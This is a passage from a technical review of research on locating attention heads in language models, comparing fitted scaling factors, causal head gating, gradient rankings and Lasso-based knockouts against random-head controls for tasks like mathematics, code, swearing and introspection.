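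Some heads may also be influential regardless of the objective. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked heads by the size of their gradients to decide which ones to train. The rankings differed only slightly between tasks, which suggests that the tasks share a hierarchy of heads. LoFiT doesn't score heads by gradient size, but the finding is a reason to compare any fitted ranking with one fitted to an unrelated task before calling its top heads specific to its task.

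Finally, a mask can only select from the parts it covers. If an experimenter attaches multipliers only to heads, the ranking will contain only heads, even when the knowledge lies in the MLPs. In the toy model, training the factors to make "Paris" more likely would select heads B and C but miss the MLP that stores the capitals, because that MLP has no multiplier.

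## What fitted scaling factors and gates have shown

In 2024, Yin and colleagues tested whether it matters which heads a fitted mask selects. They adapted Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B to TruthfulQA, MQuAKE and CLUTRR, tuning about 3% of the heads each time. Tuning helped a great deal. For example, Llama 2-7B answered 19% of the MQuAKE questions correctly before tuning and 73% afterwards. This improvement alone is weak evidence that the choice of heads matters, because tuning other heads might work just as well.

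### Selected heads against random heads

Yin and colleagues applied the same tuning to heads chosen in other ways. In one, they trained a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from untruthful ones, and kept the heads with the most accurate probes. In another, they kept the heads with the largest offsets, the vectors that LoFiT adds to head outputs in its final step. Averaged over the three models and three tasks, accuracy was 73.4% with heads chosen by scaling factors, 71.9% with probes, 69.9% with offset size and 69.4% with heads picked at random. Tuning a whole layer, also chosen with a probe, gave about 67%.

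Scaling factors therefore beat random choice by four points. The untuned models averaged about 38.5% on the same tests, so random heads already delivered 31 of the 35 points that tuning gained. The margin depends on the task, as these averages over the three models show:

| Task | Before tuning | Random heads | Heads chosen by scaling factors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 29.7% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 6.4 points |
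| MQuAKE | 22.5% | 68.1% | 73.0% | 4.9 points |
| CLUTRR | 63.2% | 88.2% | 88.7% | 0.5 points |

For single models, the margin ranged from 11.5 points (TruthfulQA with Llama 2-7B) to minus one point (CLUTRR with Llama 2-13B). Scaling factors gave the best or joint-best result in six of the nine model-task combinations. On MQuAKE with Gemma-7B, a whole layer reached 71.2% and offset size 71.0%, against 69.4% for scaling factors. Probes beat scaling factors by 0.4 points on MQuAKE with Llama 2-7B. On CLUTRR with Llama 2-13B, offset size came first and random heads second.

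These results suggest that scaling factors find heads that are somewhat better than average to adjust. But a trained adjustment works fairly well at most heads, so its success at a chosen head is weak evidence that the head had a special role before training. Yin and colleagues set the 3% figure themselves, so it does not measure how many heads a task involves. Accuracy on MQuAKE and CLUTRR kept rising until they tuned 10% to 20% of the heads, which they think is because smaller selections provide too few trainable parameters.

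*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) criticises LoFiT for setting this number by hand and for fixing the selection before the final tuning begins. Its method, JoLA, trains a gate for each head together with the edits, so the selection can change during training. JoLA uses the same kind of random gates as the 2019 pruning work on translation models.

### Heads chosen for another task

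Yin and colleagues also tuned the heads selected for one task on another task. If a high score only marked a head that is easy to train for any task, this swap would barely reduce accuracy. It reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE in all three models, by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA. With Llama 2-13B, heads selected for another task could do worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, the swap made little difference to accuracy. Yin and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR is easy enough for a model to learn without its own set of heads, which fits the small margin over random heads in the table.

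This comparison is better evidence of specificity than the one with random heads, because both sets of heads had scored highly on some task, but it covers only three tasks. The sets selected for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. That is still more overlap than random sets would have (two random sets of 32 heads out of 1,024 share one head on average, and a third of 32 is about ten), so some heads are apparently worth adjusting for several tasks. Each task's heads tended to sit in neighbouring layers, and in the Llama models those layers differed between tasks. Two random seeds selected roughly the same heads for the same task.

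None of this locates stored facts. The CLUTRR stories and the MQuAKE prompts supply the main facts the model needs, although an MQuAKE question may require it to recall a second fact. TruthfulQA comes closest to testing stored knowledge.

A further experiment suggests that tuning on TruthfulQA mostly changes how a model uses its existing knowledge. The tuning raised Llama 2-7B-Chat's accuracy on that benchmark from 33.7% to 54.5%. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, changed by only 0.2 points each, and the score on Natural Questions rose by 1.5 points. Yin and colleagues also matched the learned offsets against the model's vocabulary. The closest words for some TruthfulQA offsets included "actual", "except" and "rarely", which a careful speaker might use to qualify an answer. For CLUTRR, the closest words included names for relatives.

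LoFiT, now using 10% of the heads, did slightly less well on four other benchmarks, which cover social common sense, science, reading and school mathematics. In both Llama models, it scored 1.3 points below LoRA, a standard method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Yin and colleagues think that these tasks probably require the model to recall memorised knowledge, and that more trainable parameters help with this more than localisation does. If so, choosing heads carefully helps least on the tasks that rely most on stored knowledge, but they did not test that explanation separately.

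### Roles that change from one fit to the next

Nam and colleagues fitted their causal head gates, which identify the attention heads a task can do without, to Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and the instruction-tuned version of the 3B model. The tasks were mathematics problems, syntax tasks and multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense. They repeated the fit with ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

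They first checked the labels by switching gates off and on in order of score and comparing the probability of the correct text. The effects matched the labels. The check started with the other gates at their fitted values, so it confirms a head's label in that configuration, but the same head could behave differently in the intact model.

In the table, a head counts as facilitating or interfering if its score for that role is at least 0.5. The ranges cover the four models.

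| Task | Facilitating, overall | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit | Interfering in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Common sense | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 13.8–47.2% |

Nam and colleagues describe the sets for syntax and common sense as sparse because more than 60% of heads are irrelevant to each. But a quarter of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B is about 260, far more than the few dozen that LoFiT selects. For mathematics, over half the heads are facilitating, which is not surprising because the problems require English comprehension, several steps of reasoning and the typesetting of formulas.

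The four models have very similar score distributions, with an average pairwise correlation of 99.2%. Because the models have different numbers of heads, this presumably means that similar shares of heads fall into each role. It does not mean that the same heads have the same roles across models.

The heads that have a given role vary greatly between fits. Across all the tasks, 84% of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one of the ten fits, but far fewer kept a role in all ten. For syntax in Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating at least once, but only 1.4%, or about 14 heads, were facilitating every time. Interference was even less stable, with at most 1.3% of heads interfering in every fit for any model and task.

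The labels vary between fits, but far less than they would by chance. If each syntax fit had picked 25.6% of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would have been labelled facilitating in at least one of the ten fits, and almost none in all ten. The actual share labelled at least once is lower, and the share labelled every time is higher.

A head's label can also change between fits. For syntax in Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads were facilitating and 59.2% were interfering in at least one fit. These shares add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads had both labels. Since Nam and colleagues rarely saw a head with both labels in the same fit, most of these heads must have facilitated in one fit and interfered in another.

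Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Chance partly determines which set a fit finds. On this reading, a head has no fixed role, since it can help when its usual partners are active and interfere when the gates leave a different set open. This is plausible because every fit also minimises prediction error, so the heads it leaves open should be able to do the task reasonably well. Some of the variation could come from training that stops before the gates settle, which would make the models look more redundant than they are. Either way, a single fit gives only one of several lists of facilitating heads that the method could have produced.

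LoFiT's selections were more stable across seeds than those of causal head gating, though Yin and colleagues compared only two seeds. LoFiT is probably more stable because it makes only small adjustments to an intact model, whereas causal head gating closes many gates, and each closed gate changes what the remaining heads have to do.

The common-sense questions involve some knowledge of the world, but all three datasets measure skills by averaging over many questions. The instability is therefore not direct evidence of how many heads a single fact depends on.

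Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with an established method that copies one head's output from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. In one set of tasks, they shuffled the example answers to hide what the model was supposed to do, then looked for heads that restored the right answer. In another, the model had to continue abstract patterns such as ABA. In both cases, the heads this method identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. The comparison used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, which is generous because so many heads score highly at least once, but the same measure was used for the other heads. The agreement mainly concerns heads that identify the task or pattern, which a head can do without storing any answers.

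### Separating the task from the answer

The contrastive variant of causal head gating better distinguishes the use of knowledge from the knowledge itself. Nam and colleagues used six word tasks: giving opposites, capitalising, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, changing present tense to past, and forming plurals. Each prompt had an example version, with ten examples, and an instruction version, with an instruction and one example. They fitted one mask to preserve the instruction version of five tasks while disrupting the example version, then tried it on the sixth. They also fitted masks to preserve the example version and disrupt the instruction version.

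The masks carried over to tasks not used to train them. Accuracy on the disrupted version of the sixth task collapsed, while the other version usually kept much of its accuracy. With plurals as the sixth task, a mask against instruction following cut accuracy on instruction prompts from 98% to 0%, and on example prompts only from 98% to 92%. The opposite mask was less precise, cutting accuracy on example prompts from 98% to 0% but also on instruction prompts from 98% to 21%. Performance on the preserved version held up for three of the six tasks with instruction prompts and for four with example prompts.

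This is good evidence that the two ways of specifying a task, by instruction and by example, depend partly on different heads. One of the tasks, naming capitals, also tests stored facts. It was among the three that the model could still do from instructions after the mask had disabled learning from examples, so the model's knowledge of capitals did not depend on the heads that the mask had suppressed.

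In the opposite direction, naming capitals was not among the tasks that still worked under gating. Some heads used to follow instructions may therefore also help retrieve the answer, or the task may just tolerate gating less well. Nam and colleagues caution that understanding a task and carrying it out may use some of the same heads, and that their method shows which heads matter but not what they compute.

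### Gates for confident errors

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (October 2026), Ren, Li and colleagues used causal head gating to make models less confident in their wrong answers. They sorted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5. They then fitted gates to each group separately, using up to ten examples per group and the model's own answers as the target.

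The final mask draws on two sets of heads: those that facilitate confident errors, and those that do not facilitate confident correct answers. Ren and colleagues switched off only the highest-scoring of these, ten heads in Llama 3.1 8B and eight each in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. (Their labels do not match those of Nam and colleagues. A head whose gate follows the pressure in both directions is irrelevant in the original scheme and interfering in theirs.)

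The mask improved calibration only slightly over temperature scaling, a simple correction of the output probabilities. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.049 with the mask, meaning that its confidence differed from its accuracy by about five percentage points on average, and 0.057 with temperature scaling. Accuracy was 61% with the mask and 60% with temperature scaling, a difference well within the variation between runs.

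Comparisons between masks are more informative about localisation. When Ren and colleagues switched off all the heads that facilitated confident errors, accuracy fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of those heads evidently support correct answers too, so the experiment did not find a separate group of heads that produces only errors.

A random mask of matched size also reduced MMLU accuracy, to 21%. Ren and colleagues do not specify which of their masks it matched, but it was probably one of the larger ones, so the result may not show that the choice of ten heads matters a great deal. Ten random heads are unlikely to do so much damage. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off 50 random heads in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average score from 31.7 to 30.2 on a reading test and from 60.7% to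 42.0% on multilingual mathematics problems.

The way Ren and colleagues chose the number of heads is another problem. They tried every number from 1 to 20 and rejected any that reduced accuracy by more than 1%. A fair control would put random masks through the same selection. In any case, the study is about how confidently a model uses what it has learned, and a head that raises the probability of a wrong answer doesn't necessarily store a false fact.

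### Ranking heads for further training

*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also from October 2026, uses gradients to rank heads from their own weights, without fitted multipliers. The experiments used reinforcement learning to train only the top-ranked half of the heads, only the bottom half or only a random half. An automatic checker scored the model's answers on mathematics, instruction-following and coding tasks, and training favoured the answers that passed.

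The top half did better than the bottom half in every comparison, in two Qwen3 models and in Mistral 7B. Raising the bottom half's learning rate helped in some cases, but a gap generally remained. Random halves came much closer to the top half and did better than it in three of the 12 comparisons with the Qwen3 models, all with the smaller model. The top half's average margin over random halves was 2.8 points, and a 15-point difference on one coding test with the larger model contributed far more to that average than any other result. As with LoFiT, the ranking helps, but random selection already works well.

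Rankings from separate samples of the same task had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98, and rankings for different tasks had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96. Similarity across tasks looks much lower in LoFiT, whose selections shared less than a third of their heads, but a correlation over all the heads can be high even when the top 3% differ considerably. Gradient size also reflects how sensitive the model is to a head in general, which may be similar for many tasks.

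In another experiment, a model was trained on one task with half of its heads and then on a second task with the other half. Resetting the first half to its original weights usually removed much of what the model had gained on the first task and left the second mostly intact. For example, when Qwen3-4B learned mathematics and then instruction following, the reset lowered its mathematics score by 17.4 points and raised its instruction score by 0.8 on questions like those in training. The effect was much weaker when the model learned coding first and heads were selected for the two tasks alternately. The reset then lowered its score by 0.8 points on coding questions like those in training and raised it by 6 on a different set.

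These resets locate the effects of the new training, not the abilities the model already had. The training could change only the heads that the experimenters had left trainable. The tasks are also skills, and the experiment does not test whether a head stores a particular fact.

### Masks for reporting an internal change

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, applied masks of zeros and ones to a task that does not depend on recalling facts. They added a vector representing a concept to a model's internal state at one of ten positions in a text, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". A mask entry of 1 replaces a head's output with the same head's output from another run, instead of scaling it. They used one mask to copy outputs from a run with the added vector into a run without it, to make the model report a change that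 had not happened. They used a second mask to do the reverse, to stop the model from reporting a real change.

Each mask contained 32 heads, and both worked on new examples in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They changed the answers more than random sets of the same size from the same layers did. In a later layer, Zou and colleagues found one or two heads that help select which position the model reports. The first group affects whether the model reports anything, and it can suppress a report even when the later heads supply the location. A model can therefore have information internally and still answer as if it did not, so when a mask stops a model from giving an answer, the model may still have the information.

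The 32 heads are 3% to 4% of each model's total, but this percentage makes the result look sparser than the search showed, because Zou and colleagues searched only a limited range of middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B they searched four layers, or 128 heads, and the mask selected a quarter of them.

### How much a random control can establish

Much of this evidence depends on comparisons with random heads, and a single random set can mislead. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of how audio language models keep track of speakers, compared selected heads with several random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. Results for the random sets varied so much that the selected heads could look better or worse depending on which set was used. Larger sets did not reliably reduce this spread. It fell from 0.642 to 0.258 in one model when the sets grew from 29 to 71 heads, but rose from 0.025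 to 0.158 in another when they grew from 34 to 66. The choice of random set made no difference where the effect was about ten times the spread. Margins of three or four points, like those for LoFiT and for reinforcement learning, are hard to interpret unless they are compared with many random sets.

How much the random-head control lowers the score also depends on the task. In the multilingual experiment with 50 random heads, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6 points on mathematics problems in English and 34 on the same kind of problems in Swahili. A 30-point loss from a selected set of heads would therefore stand out in English but not in Swahili.

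Random heads may also differ from the selected ones in ways unrelated to the task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) therefore uses a stricter control: 200 sets of heads that resemble the selected set on measured features. In a model with 160 million parameters, the selected heads pushed the model away from the correct answer, and replacing their outputs improved the study's measure by 1.092 on prompts with two names. Replacing the outputs of the control sets produced changes between −0.023 and 0.056. The gap was narrower in a separately trained model of the same size, particularly on prompts with three names.

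## What happens when the top-ranked heads are switched off

A fitted mask changes many heads at once, so it can be hard to tell what a model loses when only a few are missing. Knockouts test this directly. In a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Bair and colleagues switched off five heads at a time in six Llama and Qwen models. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 60.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, but about one point on general benchmarks. The conference version's headline figure is a loss of up to 60% on standard benchmarks, compared with 65% in the first preprint.

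### Estimating each head's effect from random knockouts

The obvious way to find the most important heads is to switch off each one in turn, remove the head that does the most damage, and start again. For five heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, this greedy search takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues use a cheaper approach from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a long list of numbers, most of them near zero, from a few combined measurements:

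1. Pick a small random set of heads and set their outputs to zero.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on about 100 questions.
3. Repeat with other random sets, usually 100 or 200 times.
4. Estimate each head's effect with Lasso regression, and keep the five heads with the most negative estimates.

The regression chooses $\beta_0$ and $x$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}|x_j|$$

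where $M$ is the number of runs, $N$ is the number of heads and $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$. The entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off in that run and 0 if it was on. $\beta_0$ is the estimated accuracy with every head on, and $x_j$ is the estimated change from switching off head $j$. An estimate of −28 means that removing the head costs about 28 points.

The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for the task. It also assumes additivity, meaning that the loss from removing several heads is roughly the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, so interactions between heads amount to noise.

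If both hold, the number of runs required grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, where $k$ is the number of heads that matter. For 5 heads among 1,024, with natural logarithms, this is

$$5 \times \ln(1024/5) \approx 5 \times 5.32 \approx 27$$

The formula leaves out a constant, so the true requirement is some multiple of 27. Bair and colleagues treat the theory as informal motivation. They used 100 runs for GSM8K on this model, about a tenth of the number needed to test every head once.

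A hundred runs give very little information about any one head. Each run switched off 2% of the heads, or about 20, and the design was balanced so that each head was off in about two runs. A hundred runs form 4,950 possible pairs, so if each head's pair is random, nearly one head in five is off in the same two runs as another head, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Some of the five selected heads may therefore have been selected by chance.

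The design also makes duplicates like heads B and C in the toy model hard to find, because both have to be off in the same run. With 2% of heads off, a given pair is off together in about one run in 2,500, so 100 runs have only a 4% chance of including such a run.

The compute comparison also leaves out tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with three values for the number of runs and three for the share of heads to switch off, then keeping the combination that selects the heads that do the most damage when switched off. Trying all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 evaluations, more than testing every head once. If the same settings work for several tasks, the method does save compute, but by less than the paper's figure of up to 50 times.

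In LoFiT, the L1 penalty limits how far training adjusts each head, whereas in the regression the knockouts are already complete, and the penalty affects only how the fit divides the observed losses among the heads. A head that already works at its best strength, which LoFiT would rank last, can therefore come first in the regression. The regression also needs no gradients, so it works with any score, including a count of swear words. A coefficient of zero means that the runs gave too little evidence of an effect. A short list is again partly a product of the penalty, so it is weak evidence that few heads matter.

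### Mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming

The table gives the average loss in percentage points after Bair and colleagues removed the five heads selected for each skill. MBPP is a set of short programming problems. For swearing, the intact model's count of swear words is 100.

| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, loss | MBPP, intact | MBPP, loss | Swearing, loss | Rhyming, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
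| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 46.2 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |

Removing the mathematics heads lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Among the other skills, the largest drop was 3.7 points, which came from removing the code heads in Qwen 2.5 7B.

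Mathematics gives the best evidence of localisation. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the heads found with GSM8K also lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations, by 60 points, and switching off the heads found with Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points. The four general benchmarks used to test specificity are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution, so heads that help with any long answer could pass the specificity test. Such heads would be unlikely to affect bare calculations so much. The transfer did not hold in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, where switching off the GSM8K heads lowered the Arithmetic score by only two points and the lists for the two tests have no heads in common.

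On the MBPP coding benchmark, the Llama models lost about a fifth of their score, while the Qwen models lost more than 90%. A program that does not run fails its tests whatever the reason, so a score near zero could reflect damage to the output format as well as loss of programming ability.

The largest single loss is in swearing, but the test is crude. It consists of 12 prompts asking for swear words, and Bair and colleagues used about half of them to find the heads. The score only counts swear words, so it can't distinguish a model that has started to decline such requests from one that can no longer produce the words. The results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 30 points for two of the Qwen models.

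The mathematics results only weakly support Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger models localise skills more strongly. A model cannot lose more points than it had, so it is fairer to compare losses as a share of the original GSM8K score. In the Llama family, that share rises as the models get smaller, from 52% to 62% to 69%. In the Qwen family, the middle model lost the largest share. The 14B model also started with lower scores than the 3B model on both GSM8K and MBPP, which suggests that something other than ability, perhaps the answer format, lowered its scores.

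### How much each of the five heads contributes

Llama 3.1 8B relies mostly on two heads for mathematics. Bair and colleagues call them L16H21 and L15H13, after their layer and position in the layer, both counted from zero. Removing only these two lowers the model's GSM8K score by 35 points. Swearing and rhyming each depend mostly on a single head. Removing the top-ranked swearing head alone cut the number of swear words by 82%, and all four search methods that Bair and colleagues tried ranked that head first.

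The lists agree much less on the remaining heads. Bair and colleagues switched off each head on its own, tested the model on GSM8K, and checked how many of the heads whose loss hurt most their method had found. With 100 runs, it found on average half of the top two, a third of the top five and a fifth of the top ten. With 300 runs, it found about two thirds, a half and a quarter. They explain that only two heads matter much, so the order of the rest is mostly noise. They say they remove five to allow for errors in the search.

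That explanation is only partly convincing. In one run, removing the top-ranked head lowered the score by 28 points, and removing the other four as well, one at a time, lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. The fifth head had a larger effect than the second, third or fourth, which would be unexpected if the later heads were mostly noise. Using more runs also identified sets of heads whose removal did more damage. The average drop on GSM8K rose from 40.6 points with 100 runs to 52.4 with 300, compared with 55.4 for the full greedy search.

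Earlier work on arithmetic, which Bair and colleagues cite, suggests what the two main heads do. For a calculation such as 48 + 76, L16H21 tends to attend to the first number and L15H13 to the second. Apparently they carry the numbers to where the model works out the answer. If the numbers don't get there, the model will fail at arithmetic even if the parts that do the adding are intact, just as the toy model fails on capitals without heads B and C. This also helps explain why results were poor when the selected heads were kept and most others were switched off.

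### Universal heads

The search sometimes returned heads that affect almost everything, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. They found these heads in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. Llama 3.1 8B has three, including the second-layer head mentioned at the start, whose removal lowered the mathematics score by 81 points.

Removing this head produced failures unlike ordinary wrong answers. On GSM8K, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning. On MBPP, it answered every question with the same prime-checking function, and on another coding test it printed only a string of punctuation marks. Another of the three heads attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the beginning of the text. Many heads in language models attend to this marker, and Bair and colleagues suggest that the universal head helps set up the pattern.

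Switching off even these heads does not break every task. Switching off one of them wrecked mathematics and code in Llama 3.1 8B but left swearing and rhyming almost unchanged. Switching off another lowered the score on GSM8K by 77 points and on a test of common-sense sentence completion by 48, but on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, by only 0.2. A specificity test that used MMLU alone would have wrongly classed this second head as specific to mathematics.

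Bair and colleagues removed the universal heads from their lists before measuring the results in the table. That is reasonable for finding heads for particular skills, but it means that some of the specificity comes from the filter. Universal and specific heads can also be hard to tell apart. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the model with the largest loss, four of the five mathematics heads are in the first two layers, and one of them is also on the model's list for rhyming. These early heads are less likely to have a role as narrow as retrieving a number.

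### Five heads or half of them

These results and those of causal head gating can both be right, although they seem to clash, because the two methods measure different things. Using causal head gating, Nam and colleagues found that about half of all heads facilitate mathematics. In Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the heads, or about 260, did so in all ten fits.

Suppose that removing any one of five heads lowers the test score by 8 points, and removing any one of 500 others lowers it by 0.05 points. On a test of 100 questions, each question is worth one point, so the test can't detect the smaller effects and the regression lists only five heads. But removing all 500 together would lower the score by 25 points. A gating fit that closed them would make noticeably worse predictions, so it keeps most of them open and reports about 505 facilitating heads.

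Three features of the real experiments push the results apart in this way. Nam and colleagues scored the probability of every word in a worked solution, which registers slight changes in grammar or typesetting, while GSM8K counts only whether the final answer is right. Their baseline also differs, because each head probably matters more once many other gates have closed than in the nearly intact models that Bair and colleagues tested. Finally, Nam and colleagues kept their penalty weak so that a small benefit could hold a gate open, whereas the Lasso sets small effects to zero. With 100 runs, the regression could not have identified 260 heads even if all of them mattered. (The models are not identical either, since Bair and colleagues used the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions and Nam and colleagues used the base version.)

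In a summary for general readers, Bair and colleagues write that five heads can be responsible for a model's ability to do mathematics. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the ability depends heavily on a few heads but also needs many others. It would be useful to check whether L16H21 and L15H13 stay open in every gating fit. If they did not, the explanation above would be doubtful, because a head whose removal does so much damage should be hard to do without.

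### Heads whose removal improves a task

Switching off some heads raises accuracy. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models of about 3 billion parameters. They switched off each head on its own and kept the ten whose removal raised accuracy most, or lowered it least, on a set of practice questions. They then tried all 175 combinations of one to three of these heads and tested the best combination on new questions.

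Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. The largest gain was for SmolLM3 on Arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%, followed by Llama 3.2 3B on the same test, from 68.0% to 74.3%. Most of the other gains were between one and three points. Some of these could be due to chance (a gain of 1.6 points on MBPP is eight extra problems out of 500), but 12 gains out of 12 would be unlikely by chance.

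Nguyen and colleagues show with a small mathematical model that training can leave a harmful head in place even when it succeeds completely. The model learns two tasks that share an input $U$. Task A requires ignoring $U$, and task B requires multiplying it by $a$. The model has no way to distinguish the tasks, so the best compromise is to multiply $U$ by $a/2$, which gives each task an average squared error of $a^2/4$.

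The model has three heads, and training from very small random weights concentrates each input in one of them. With probability 4/9, the head that handles $U$ handles neither of the other two inputs, which the tasks need separately. Removing that head reduces the error on task A to zero but raises the error on task B to $a^2$. The head harms task A because it is useful for task B. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this explains the gains in real models, where the cause is unknown.

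The result means that accuracy can rise above the intact model's score when a head is switched off. For localisation, a knockout therefore measures a head's net effect on accuracy, which combines the loss of whatever the head contributed with the removal of any interference it caused. A head that both contributes and interferes could show no effect.

### Which random heads to compare with

Bair and colleagues also switched off random sets of five heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell by an average of 6.0 points on GSM8K (mathematics) and 1.2 on MBPP (code), compared with 40.6 and 11.7 for the selected heads. The difference in mathematics is far too large to attribute to chance. The selected heads also had a larger effect on code, but that result is much less secure because the standard deviation was 2.3 points for the random sets and 3.8 for the selected sets.

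Switching off larger random sets of heads can also do serious damage, as the multilingual experiment with Llama 3.1 8B showed. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* also reports that switching off 50 random heads in Qwen 2.5 7B lowered its average score on the mathematics problems from 24.7% to 13.1%. Fifty heads are 5% to 6% of the total in these models. A 15-point loss after switching off 50 selected heads might therefore be no greater than the loss from switching off 50 random ones.

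The same experiments show how much the verdict can depend on the number of heads. The study compared random heads with "retrieval heads", which copy information from the prompt, and with a third group that carries retrieved information over into the language of the answer. These are the losses on the mathematics problems, in percentage points:

| Heads switched off | Qwen, random | Qwen, retrieval | Qwen, third group | Llama, random | Llama, retrieval | Llama, third group |
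|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 37.9 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 11.6 | 20.5 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 47.6 | 58.2 |

Retrieval heads appear to matter less than random ones when 15 heads are switched off, but more when 25 are. In Qwen, switching off 25 random heads did less damage than switching off 15, presumably because of which heads were drawn. Only the third group stands out at every group size.

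It is also unclear what this study did to the heads. According to the paper, it replaced all of a head's attention scores with the same large negative number so that its attention weights would approach zero. But the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, gives equal weights to equal scores. If the code follows the formula, the head averaged over all the tokens it could attend to instead of being silenced. This still disrupts the head, but in a different way from the method Bair and colleagues used, so the damage from switching off random heads is not directly comparable between the two studies.

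*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that some programs also make the mistake of trying to remove a head by zeroing a slice of the attention block's final output. By then, the output projection has already mixed the heads together, so the slice contains a little of each. The intervention has to come before the projection.

The same study sets a better standard for controls. It selected five heads in GPT-2 using one set of prompts, measured the effect of switching them off on another, and compared this with switching off 1,000 random sets of heads, some matched by layer. Switching off the selected heads hurt performance far more than either kind of control. The study also recommends a continuous measure instead of accuracy, because accuracy can't fall further when a model already fails a task.

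The number of random head sets drawn as controls limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 sets, the strongest possible result is that the selected heads beat all 20, which has a probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%, if they are no different from the random ones. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) began with 20 draws in a model that handles images and text, and later used 250 for its most important comparisons. One selected set beat all 20 controls matched on layer and attention to the image, but did not beat all 20 matched on layer alone, so a control that looks stricter may be easier to beat.

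### Interactions and compensation

*ProxySPEX* (2025) does not assume that the effects of individual heads add up. It also measures a model with random heads switched off, but it fits the results with decision trees, which can represent interactions between heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method selected which heads to keep within groups of three layers for a set of American history questions. The pruned models were more accurate than models pruned using a Lasso or the best of 5,000 random sets of heads. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the effect in deeper layers.

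Bair and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K and found little difference. Switching off the five heads found by their own method, which used 300 runs over the whole model, lowered the score by 41.1 points. Switching off the five found by ProxySPEX, which used 500 runs, lowered it by 41.9. The setup hurt ProxySPEX by giving it a tenth of its usual number of runs, but helped it by limiting the search to three layers, including the two that contain L15H13 and L16H21. Additivity is probably good enough for finding one or two heads with very large effects, but it is a poorer assumption when an experimenter removes many heads or when heads can compensate for each other.

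McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this finding to single heads on ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers of the models it tested, switching off the head changed the model's output by less than the head's direct contribution, because other components partly compensated. This compensation was imperfect and varied across texts.

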